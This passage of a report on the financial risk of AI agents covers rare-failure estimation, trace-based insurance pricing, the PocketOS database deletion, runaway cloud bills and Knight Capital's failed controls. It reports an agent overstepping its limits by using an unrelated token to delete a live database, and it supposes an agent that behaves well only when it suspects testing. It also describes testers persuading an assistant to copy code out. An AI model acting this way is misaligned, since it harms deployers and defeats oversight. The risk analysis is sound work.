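Other researchers directly estimate the probability of one particular failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from forecasting, which is better suited to predicting when failures will emerge as use grows. Direct estimation takes many attempts without special techniques. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts.

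Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model so that it fails more often, then use its failures to estimate how often the original fails. If the altered model fails in one run out of ten, and the original is a million times less likely to produce those outputs, the original's failure rate is about 1 in 10 million. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

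The events in those tests were mostly simple, such as the appearance of certain words, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, estimates for the rarest events could still be off by up to a factor of about 16. The estimate can also be far too low if the altered model misses some of the ways in which the original fails. The method requires the model's internal weights, so the user of a closed commercial model would have to rely on its provider. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original, unaltered model and keeps shifting effort to partly written outputs that seem closer to the failure.

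All of these methods estimate probabilities, so the deployer still has to estimate how much each failure would cost. Direct estimation also covers only failures that someone has thought to define. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. A deployer would have to specify which data and which combinations count.

### Estimating from records of agents' actions

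*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tries to get from an agent's behaviour to a sum of money. It proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which estimates an insurer's expected payment from a trace, meaning the record of an agent's tool calls and messages during a task. Fixed rules score each action on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility (α) | How hard the action is to undo |
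| Blast radius (β) | How many files, services or outside parties it affects |
| Uncertainty (γ) | How unsure the agent's choice of action is |
| Timing (δ) | Where the action falls in the task |
| Attribution (ε) | How clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss |

The risk of an action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

where the weights w depend on the type of work and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, reading a file scores zero however many files the agent reads. The risk of the whole trace, R, is 60 percent of the average score plus 40 percent of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. A second formula, p = σ(aR + b), converts R into a probability of failure.

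The expected insured loss is then

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit and ρ the share the customer keeps. The factor v is a discount for losses that would be hard to pin on the agent. For a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 100,000 dollars, with a deductible of 2,000, a limit of 80,000, a customer share of 20 percent and v at 0.9, the expected insured loss L is 28.80 dollars. If the insurer accepted the claim in full, it would pay 64,000 dollars and leave the deployer with a loss of 36,000. A deployer worried about survival needs to know that remaining loss, which L doesn't show.

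One of the study's worked cases is a migration. A coding agent reads six files, edits a program, runs its tests, migrates a live database without a trial run and checks the result. The migration scores 0.621 and dominates the trace. The formula gives a failure probability of 22.1 percent and, for an assumed stake of 29,200 dollars, an expected loss of 6,453 dollars. That probability is over 400 times the 1 in 2,000 in this report's example. It comes from default values for a and b, which also give a 4.7 percent chance of failure for a trace that contains only reading. A deployer would have to replace those defaults with values estimated from its own failures, and it may not have had any.

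The study simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer, from read-only users with average assets of $2,000 to financial firms with average assets of $250,000. In this simulation, the average pricing error was $17,700 when an insurer charged every customer of a product the same price, and $569 when it based prices on traces.

The simulation's design almost guaranteed a large improvement. The program drew a hidden failure rate for each task, then generated the trace's risk scores from that rate with some noise. The "true" loss was the hidden rate multiplied by an assumed severity. The result shows the pricing method works if traces reveal risk this clearly, but real traces may not. Part of the gain also comes from charging financial firms more than read-only users, which an insurer could do without looking at traces.

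On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk signal was modestly predictive of failure. The study measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on sequences of tool calls | 0.676 |
| Simple model of which tools the agent used | 0.658 |
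| The study's calibrated risk model | 0.637 |
| The trace score R alone | 0.548 |

The paper attributes the 0.637 to the five dimensions, with only a and b fitted to data. Those two numbers can stretch or shift a score, but they can change its ranking of the runs only by reversing it, so the model must use more information than R. The failures were also unfinished or incorrect coding tasks, most of which would cause little loss. In a small test on customer-service tasks, the signal could even be reversed, because agents that took few actions had sometimes failed by not acting.

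The study also assigned dollar losses to 1,000 of these coding traces and simulated a control that called for a review or a protected test environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. The control reduced expected shortfall at 5 percent by 72 percent, to $3,069, and intervened in 18.8 percent of tasks. Stopping every use of a dangerous tool required intervening in 25.7 percent of tasks and left an expected shortfall of $5,018.

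The agents' actions were real, but the study assumed the value of the assets, the severity of each failure and the share of the loss that a review would prevent. The same rules determined both when to intervene and how much each intervention saved. The 72 percent figure therefore shows that the assumed losses were concentrated in a few recognisable tasks, but whether real losses are equally concentrated remains unknown.

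An expert audit partly supports the labels. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, but reviewing suggested labels tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. They fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. According to the paper, the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts, and the method applies only to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past tasks.

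Better estimates didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. One pricing formula, in the style of the Agentic Risk Standard, discounted premiums for collateral. For the migration trace above, it set a premium of about $3,732, well below the expected loss of $6,453. Premiums set this way covered claims in at most 4.5 percent of simulated periods. A formula with a large charge for tail losses raised that share to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought insurance.

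### Repeated errors, new models and deliberate failures

Most of these methods treat an agent's tasks as independent draws from a stable process, but software often makes the same mistake every time it meets the same conditions. Suppose the small deployer's 200 migrations a year come from 10 customers with 20 databases each, and the agent's success depends entirely on how the customer set up its systems. A year without failures is then evidence about only 10 cases. The upper bound on the share of customers with a dangerous setup is 26 percent, compared with the 1.5 percent that the rule of three gives for 200 independent tasks. If a customer with a dangerous setup arrives, all 20 of its migrations could fail, for a loss of 2 million dollars.

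For each new customer, the deployer can protect itself by migrating one database and checking the result before migrating the rest. This works for errors that show up quickly. If nobody opens the old records until the annual audit, the agent may have repeated a mistake many times by then.

A new version of the model makes the earlier record less relevant. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the small deployer completes 50 migrations with each version, and a clean record supports an upper bound of only about 6 percent, which is 15 times the break-even rate. The deployer can rerun old tasks on copied data to check that the new version still handles them, but it may also fail in ways that no old task would reveal. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends that insurers reassess the risk after every major upgrade.

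Small differences between tests and real use can greatly change the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of conditions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of tasks is large enough.

Deliberate failures are even harder to estimate, because they don't happen at random. An attacker who can plant instructions in an agent's email may wait until the agent handles an unusually large payment. A misaligned agent might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Six thousand tasks without a failure would then put no upper bound on the chance of failure in the next one, because the attacker or the agent may not have chosen to act yet.

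A failure also costs more when someone chooses its timing. Suppose migrations put 100,000 dollars at risk on average but 400,000 in the largest case. Random failures would cost 100,000 dollars on average, but someone choosing when to cause a failure would choose the largest migration. A deployer that takes this possibility seriously should plan for the largest loss the agent could cause. Fudenberg and Liang's model of a hostile AI leads to similar advice.

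### Whether the ceiling is enough

A deployer can avoid ruin without estimating how likely its agent is to fail, as long as the total loss the agent can cause is capped below what the deployer can absorb. If the small deployer's agent can reach only assets worth 20,000 dollars in total, the deployer survives whether the agent fails once in 2,000 tasks or every time, and whether it fails by accident or on purpose. The cap has to cover everything the agent can do before someone stops it. A cap of 5,000 dollars on each migration still allows a loss of 1 million dollars over a year of 200 migrations.

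The deployer still needs a failure rate to decide whether the agent is worth using, but a low ceiling makes this much easier to establish. By the expected-value rule and the rule of three, the number of clean tasks needed to show that delegation pays is about

3 × (1 + L/G)

where L is the loss from a failure and G the gain from a success. With 100,000 dollars at stake and 400 to gain, that is about 750 migrations. If a tested backup limits the loss to 5,000 dollars, it is about 40, or ten weeks' work. The backup doesn't make the agent more reliable, but the deployer can learn whether the agent is reliable enough before the provider replaces the model.

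The ceiling is less useful to the large deployer, since 4.12 million dollars is only 7 percent of its loss capacity. This deployer has to compare average losses with average savings, so it needs a failure rate for each kind of action. It can estimate these rates by counting small errors in its records and running thousands of tests on copied data. For failures too rare to appear in either, it should treat any single estimate of the rate as uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and check whether its decision would change at the high end. With a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the migrations save an average of 70,000 dollars a year, but at 1 in 200 they would lose about 20,000.

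Insurers have to estimate probabilities, because a ceiling on losses is enough to set reserves but not premiums. Until they have claims data, they will have to rely on scenarios, policy limits and a generous markup. Firms trying to limit harm to other people can use a ceiling if it includes those people's losses. Those losses may be harder to price than the firm's own, since a customer's records can be worth far more to the customer than the firm's fee for moving them.

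## Whether small deployers are more exposed

The migration example assumes that a failure costs both deployers the same 100,000 dollars, which almost guarantees that the small deployer looks more exposed. In practice, large firms have more customers, bigger databases and more money in the bank, so an agent could also do more damage there. Whether the same agent is more dangerous to a small deployer depends partly on how fast the possible loss grows with the deployer's size.

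### How losses grow with size

Suppose one deployer has k times the reserve of another, and its worst loss is kˢ times as large. The share of its reserve at risk is then kˢ⁻¹ times the other's share. The larger deployer is therefore less exposed if s is below 1, equally exposed if s is 1, and more exposed if s is above 1. The table shows the results for k = 1,000.

| s | Large deployer's worst loss | Share of its 60-million-dollar reserve |
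|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 dollars | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 million dollars | 5.3% |
| 1 | 100 million dollars | 167% |
| 1.2 | 398 million dollars | 663% |

The value of s probably differs between kinds of loss. A runaway cloud bill depends on how fast the agent spends and what the provider charges, so s should be fairly low. For deleted customer records, s may be closer to 1, since a firm with more customers has more records to lose. Bank regulators assume that s is slightly above 1 for operational losses as a whole, since the Basel Committee's formula applies a higher rate to larger banks' additional volume.

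Large firms also give their agents more work, but independent failures average out. If the large deployer did 200,000 migrations a year instead of 200, its reserve would run out only if failures reached six times the expected number. The small deployer, with a thousandth of the work and a thousandth of the reserve, still has a 9.5 percent yearly chance of ruin.

This advantage disappears if failures share a cause. If a faulty update spoiled every migration for a week, the large deployer would lose about 385 million dollars and the small one about 400,000 dollars, in each case more than six times its reserve.

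### Runaway bills in 2026

Several deployers lost money in 2026 because an agent spent far more than they expected. The smallest was a hobbyist who wanted an index of DN42, a network on which volunteers practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a participant's account, describes the agent's attempt to join the network. The hobbyist had given the agent access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account.

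InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five powerful servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and then repeatedly reran the same set-up instructions, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Other participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. At that price, the bill would have covered more than 100 years of service.

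The operator asked the DN42 mailing list for cryptocurrency donations and later said AWS had cut the bill to $1,894. Logan Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, notes that these details are based on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. The appeal for donations suggests the bill was hard to pay, but it doesn't prove insolvency.

A much larger bill did less harm to a much larger firm. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A global financial firm used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted blank value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It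 also disrupted live transactions, so the firm's total loss was probably higher.

The chief executive of Maxio, a software company heading towards $100 million in yearly revenue, ran up a $1,000 bill in a weekend of coding with an agent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, quotes him as saying that "a thousand is not that much". His prepaid balance automatically refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach a spending limit, but he has no limit.

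Amazon itself made a more expensive mistake. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for menial coding tasks. Amazon's revenue in 2024 was about $638 billion, so it took in that much in less than two minutes.

These bills grew with the deployer's size, but much less than proportionally. If the hobbyist earned 50,000 dollars a year, Amazon's revenue was more than 12 million times that, but its bill was only about 276 times the hobbyist's. The comparison is rough because one bill built up in a day and the other over months, and five or six publicised cases can't establish a general rule. Still, the cases fit the expectation that s is well below 1 for this kind of loss.

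According to chat logs that InfoQ cites, the hobbyist concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", which is the reliability view. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, instead recommended "guardrails first, autonomy second". An agent that could launch only small servers would have caused a small bill even if it had made the same mistake.

### Cash buffers

A profitable small firm can fail after a modest loss because it may not have the cash to pay for it. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median small business in its sample had enough cash to cover 27 days of its usual outflows if money stopped coming in. A quarter of the businesses had enough for fewer than 13 days.

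The median firm paid out 374 dollars a day, so 27 days of cash came to about 10,000 dollars. Prices have risen by more than a third since the institute collected its data in 2015. If cash holdings kept pace, a similar firm would now have about 14,000 dollars. It could pay the hobbyist's original bill and keep about half its cash. The financial firm's 50,000 dollars would be more than three times the small firm's cash.

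InfoQ reports that a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS 10 to 15 dollars a month, was charged 14,000 dollars for a single day. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The cause was theft, not an agent's mistake, but the case shows that a customer's past spending does little to limit its next bill.

Cash buffers don't account for credit or for any fall in income after a failure. A computing bill doesn't drive customers away, so the deployer still has income.

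### Learning from failures

A deployer learns an agent's failure rate from experience, and small firms usually have less of it. If an agent fails once in 2,000 migrations, a firm that does 50,000 a quarter would see about 25 failures in that time, enough to estimate the rate to within about 40 percent. The small deployer does only 50 a quarter. By the rule of three, 50 migrations without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent, a limit 120 times the actual rate.

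This difference comes from the amount of work, not from wealth. The original large deployer also does only 200 migrations a year, so it learns no faster than the small one. But the large deployer can survive its first failure and investigate the cause, while the same failure puts the small one out of business.

Closures also distort what small deployers can learn from one another. Suppose 1,000 of them each run the migration agent for five years. About 607 avoid a failure and are still in business. If the true failure rate were 1 in 400, only about 82 would be left. Every surviving firm has a perfect record in both cases, so an owner who asked the survivors about the agent would hear only praise at either rate.

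Small deployers can partly make up for this with other people's evidence, such as public tests, the provider's incident reports and accounts like Lan Tian's. Anyone who read about the DN42 bill could check their own cloud permissions the same day. Such accounts are more useful for identifying a type of failure than for estimating how often it will happen with a particular agent, database and set of permissions.

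### Controls, staff and backups

Many precautions cost about the same no matter how much work an agent does. Suppose a monitoring system costs $30,000 a year and prevents half of all failed migrations.

| | 200 migrations a year | 200,000 migrations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring per migration | 150 dollars | 0.15 dollars |
| Average direct loss prevented per year | 5,000 dollars | 5 million dollars |
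| Worth buying on direct losses alone | No | Yes |

The system would also halve the small deployer's owners' risk of losing the business. Including this benefit, and with the business valued as before, the system is worth about $28,000 a year to them. That is still slightly less than it costs, so it would be sensible for them to go without it. The same agent with the same authority would then fail twice as often at the small firm as at the large one.

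Some precautions have a low fixed cost. InfoQ's recommendations for AWS customers need no new software, only time from someone who knows the relevant settings exist. A customer can put each agent in a separate account, allow it to use only the models it needs, block expensive servers, and set an alert for when the agent launches a server. Billing data can arrive up to 24 hours late, so a warning based on spending may come after the money is gone. The three-person agency had planned to use a cheap Claude model for less than 100 dollars, but its keys gave full access to the AI service, and AWS had made every model available by default.

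A small firm may also have nobody to watch the agent overnight, and only one person who can repair the damage. If that person spends a month restoring a database, other customers have to wait. By the earlier calculation, each extra month of recovery lowers the loss the small deployer can absorb by another 10,000 dollars. Without a recent backup, the repair may be impossible however much the firm spends.

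A small deployer may notice a loss sooner than a large company, though. The hobbyist noticed the bill within a day because it was a large charge on a card, while Udinmwen reports that nobody at Amazon noticed its overspending for nearly five months. An owner who reads every bank statement may catch a mistake that a large company would miss among thousands of invoices.

### What providers repay

Standard contracts limit what a provider has to pay if its service causes a loss. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms and the AWS customer agreement capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

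Under a cap of twelve months' fees, a small deployer that pays 200 dollars a month for a model could recover at most 2,400 dollars of a 100,000-dollar loss. A company that pays 200,000 dollars a month would have a cap of 2.4 million dollars, enough to cover the same loss in full, and might also have the bargaining power to negotiate better terms. But the contracts exclude many losses, such as lost profits, and a provider may owe nothing if the agent misused permissions the customer gave it. The cap therefore disadvantages small deployers less than the figures suggest, since even a large deployer would bear most losses from its agents.

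If the large company's losses grew in proportion to its spending, the cap would cover the same share of losses at both firms. Small deployers are at a disadvantage when a loss is about the same size for everyone.

Providers sometimes forgive more than their contracts require. AWS reduced the hobbyist's bill by 71 percent. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a student who was billed £11,550 for training a model further on new data. Google reduced the bill by 75 percent, to £2,887.72. No agent was involved, but the case shows that a provider's goodwill may not be enough for someone with little money. The original bill equalled more than five years of the student's disposable income, and the reduced bill still equalled 16 months of it.

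AWS has also refunded a whole bill as an exception. In *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, Willison (2024) describes a customer who gave an online storage bucket a name that a popular program already used as a placeholder. The bucket received 100 million requests in a day, at $5 per million.

A small deployer can't count on having its bill reduced. If it could count on a 70 percent reduction, its 60,000 dollars would cover a computing bill of 200,000 dollars. But Maxio's chief executive complained to Lichtenberg that Claude has "no refund button", and published cases may overstate how common reductions are, because people who get one may be more likely to write about it or because providers may be more generous once a case attracts attention. A refund may also come too late to help with wages, since the provider may charge the customer's card first and consider a refund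 later. And a provider can forgive only its own charges, not what the deployer owes customers whose records the agent deleted. Insurance might cover that debt, though some policies now exclude AI and insurers have published few details of the new ones for small firms.

### Barings and Société Générale

Banking offers an older comparison. Two banks each let a trader take risks on their behalf, and both traders hid enormous losses from their banks.

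| | Barings, 1995 | Société Générale, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Nick Leeson | Jérôme Kerviel |
| Loss | 827 million pounds | 4.9 billion euros |
| Loss compared with the bank's capital | About twice | About a sixth |
| Outcome | Collapsed, and ING bought it for 1 pound | Raised 5.5 billion euros from shareholders and continued |

Société Générale lost about five times as much as Barings in dollars, but it survived because it had far more capital. Investors were also willing to put more money into a bank that had closed the trader's positions and could state its loss. When the Bank of England tried to organise a rescue of Barings over a weekend, Leeson's positions were still open and nobody could say how much more they would lose. A deployer that can't establish what its agent has done may have similar trouble persuading a lender to help.

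The comparison supports measuring a loss against reserves, but it is weaker evidence about small firms in general, because Barings was a well-known bank with thousands of employees. It was vulnerable partly because Leeson ran both the trading in Singapore and the office that was supposed to check it. Small firms often combine jobs like this. Société Générale had a large, separate control staff, but Kerviel still evaded it.

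### Access and limited liability

Large firms usually have more for an agent to damage. The financial firm's agent could read and change internal billing databases directly, so a fault in one record disrupted live transactions. Mandiant also describes an attack on a software provider in which an intruder took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The intruder then spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's code repositories, whereas a two-person web shop might have only three repositories in total.

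*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to an outside account that the testers controlled. It already had permission to read the code and to send files to the website that hosted the account. Large firms are likely to have many such assistants, each with access to systems that a small business doesn't own.

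But an agent at a small firm may reach a larger share of the business. A shop often keeps its orders, customer records and website under one administrator login. A large company can give an agent access to one department and keep the others separate, although the financial firm evidently gave its agent more access than it needed. The large company's worst loss may be higher in dollars but a smaller share of what it owns. An agent can also spend money the deployer doesn't have. The three-person agency had little for an intruder to take, but its keys were valuable because they let strangers use AI models at its expense.

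A large firm with 500 agents will have more failures than a small firm with one, even if each agent is equally reliable. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, and that Amazon spent 500 million dollars on AI in one month after giving employees access without usage caps. Those sums would have bankrupted almost any smaller company, but a smaller company could hardly have spent them, because it would have had far fewer employees and its card would have been declined much sooner.

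Limited liability protects some small owners from the full loss. Suppose an owner has 60,000 dollars in a company and another 300,000 in her home. The company's agent causes 400,000 dollars of harm, and the company closes. If a court doesn't hold her personally responsible, she loses a sixth of her wealth, which is about the share of its capital that Société Générale lost. Her customers bear the rest of the loss, and she can start another business.

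Many of the smallest deployers lack the protection of limited liability. The hobbyist and the student had no company, so they were personally liable to the cloud provider. Banks often ask the owners of small companies to guarantee loans personally, which puts their homes back at risk. Where limited liability does apply, it reduces what the owner loses if the company is ruined, but it doesn't make ruin less likely.

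### Missing data on firm size

No one seems to have collected systematic data on whether agents ruin small deployers more often than large ones. Existing incident collections can't be used to calculate an overall failure rate, let alone separate rates for small and large firms. A proper comparison would also require knowing each deployer's reserves before the loss and whether it was still operating a year later.

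Surveys of spending come closer to a representative sample, but they don't measure whether a company could absorb its losses. Lichtenberg cites one by the security company WitnessAI in which 68 percent of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. A 20 percent overrun might be trivial for one company and put another out of business, and the survey also leaves out companies that have already closed.

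News coverage is also biased toward large or entertaining losses. A loss of 1.8 million dollars at Amazon is newsworthy even though the company can easily afford it. The DN42 bill became widely known because the agent's behaviour was entertaining, and Lan Tian filed the account under "Fun". A shop that shuts down quietly after an agent deletes its orders may never appear in records of AI failures. Public cases could therefore understate small deployers' risk of ruin, but they can't show by how much.

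## Whether limits on an agent hold in practice

A loss budget protects a deployer only if the agent has no way around it. In April 2026 a small software company found that its coding agent could delete its entire live database, a power nobody there had meant to give it.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, describes an incident on Friday 24 April, when PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

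To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used a single request to delete the volume that held the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume, so the newest copy it could still use was three months old.

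On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane.

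In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately. The nine seconds, the token's original purpose and the harm to customers come only from Crane's account. Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

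Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but Railway's site didn't make that option obvious. Abdelwahab says a project token restricts where a program can act, but doesn't mention any limit on what it can do there. A project token created to change the domains of PocketOS's live system might therefore still have let the agent delete that system's data.

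### Intended and actual authority

An agent's intended authority is what its deployer means to let it do. Its actual authority is everything its tools and any credentials it can find allow it to do. PocketOS intended its agent to work on a test system, but had unknowingly given it the authority to delete anything in the company's Railway account, including the company's database.

Written instructions don't close this gap. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The agent can learn the deployer's intentions from them, but they don't change what the token permits.

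A deployer that sizes an agent's authority to the losses it can absorb has to count everything the agent can actually do. A list of the accounts PocketOS had knowingly given the agent would have left out the live database. A deployer would have to search every file the agent can read for credentials, then check what each one permits. The safest way to check is to try the forbidden actions on a test account, since Crane had misjudged what a token he created himself would permit.

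### Recoverable and final losses

Six months later, in October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the claim came from unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 was investigating a mishap at its own production partner, but its finding is still better evidence than anonymous claims, so the case shouldn't be counted as an agent failure.

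It is still a useful comparison, because the harm from a deletion depends on what copies survive, whoever caused it.

| | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Coding agent | Human error, according to TV4 |
| The firm's own backup | Newest usable copy three months old | Failed |
| What survived | Railway's offsite copy | The raw footage |
| What came back | The database | Nothing that editors had already cut |
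| Final loss | A weekend of disrupted business | The editing work and the November premiere |

Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that the deletion destroyed hundreds of days of work. TV4's programme director told the newspaper that the surviving footage meant there was "no problem" apart from lost time, though the delay pushed the show into 2027. A large broadcaster can absorb such a delay, but a small producer paid on delivery might run out of money before finishing the new edit.

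PocketOS was lucky that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of fires and hardware failures. Crane didn't know that one of them could help him, and the deletion had made his ordinary backups look unavailable. When estimating its largest loss, a deployer should count only copies that it knows about and has restored.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

No law appears to require agent deployers to set a loss budget, but US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange have had a similar duty since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, partly to stop these brokers from endangering their own finances.

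The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set credit and capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a threshold or that looks mistaken or duplicated. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

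The rule doesn't set the size of the thresholds. SEC staff leave that to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. A broker could therefore comply with the rule and still set its thresholds too high to prevent ruinous losses.

The design resembles Chen's gate but is easier to apply because every trading order, unlike a request to delete a database, has a price and a quantity.

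### Why Knight Capital's controls failed

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the rule took effect, its automated trading system lost the firm more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The system was ordinary software, much simpler than an AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

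Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted completed trades so that it would stop when an order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

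When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. It made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but didn't own.

Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
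|---|---|
| Limit of 2 million dollars on the account that received the trades | No software connected the limit to the router |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that were still outstanding |
| Limit on how far an order's price could stray from the market | It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
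| 97 automatic emails about the error, sent before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the account's limit. If they built up evenly, they passed that limit of 2 million dollars within the first second. At that rate, even a limit of 100 million dollars, enforced before each order, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight would then have lost about 7 million dollars, assuming the same ratio of loss to position. The firm knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

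Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule in several ways. Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router and no automatic link between its capital thresholds and its orders. When it first assessed its controls under the rule, it mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After losing nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data, Knight fixed only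 that problem. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

The SEC described the case against Knight as its first under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, which had already nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

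Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that run separate controls without adding up the exposure across them, raise a limit for a day and don't lower it again, or rely on an outside company's tools without understanding how they work. An agent deployer could easily make all of these mistakes, and would have no regulator checking for them.

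### Limits available to agent deployers

Deployers can now buy or switch on several kinds of limit. They protect against different losses, and some don't limit losses at all.

| Limit | Loss it bounds | Loss it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced spending cap | One provider's charges for the capped service | Charges during the delay, other services, and any harm besides charges |
| Alert | None by itself | Everything until someone acts |
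| Prepaid balance without refills | Roughly the balance | Usage that the provider meters late |
| Self-refilling wallet | None below the card's own limit | Every further refill |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss of data, if someone notices in time | Downtime, altered records and deletions by another route |
| Separate backup | Loss of data older than the last good copy | Newer work, the time to restore, leaks and payments |
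| Human approval | Harm from actions the reviewer refuses | Mistakes the reviewer misses and actions that never reach the reviewer |

### Spending caps and alerts

An enforced spending cap works outside the model, so the agent can't get past it by arguing. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service once its estimated charges for the month pass a set amount. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, all for running AI models or customers' own programs on demand. The cap therefore wouldn't stop an agent from renting ordinary servers, as the hobbyist's agent did at AWS.

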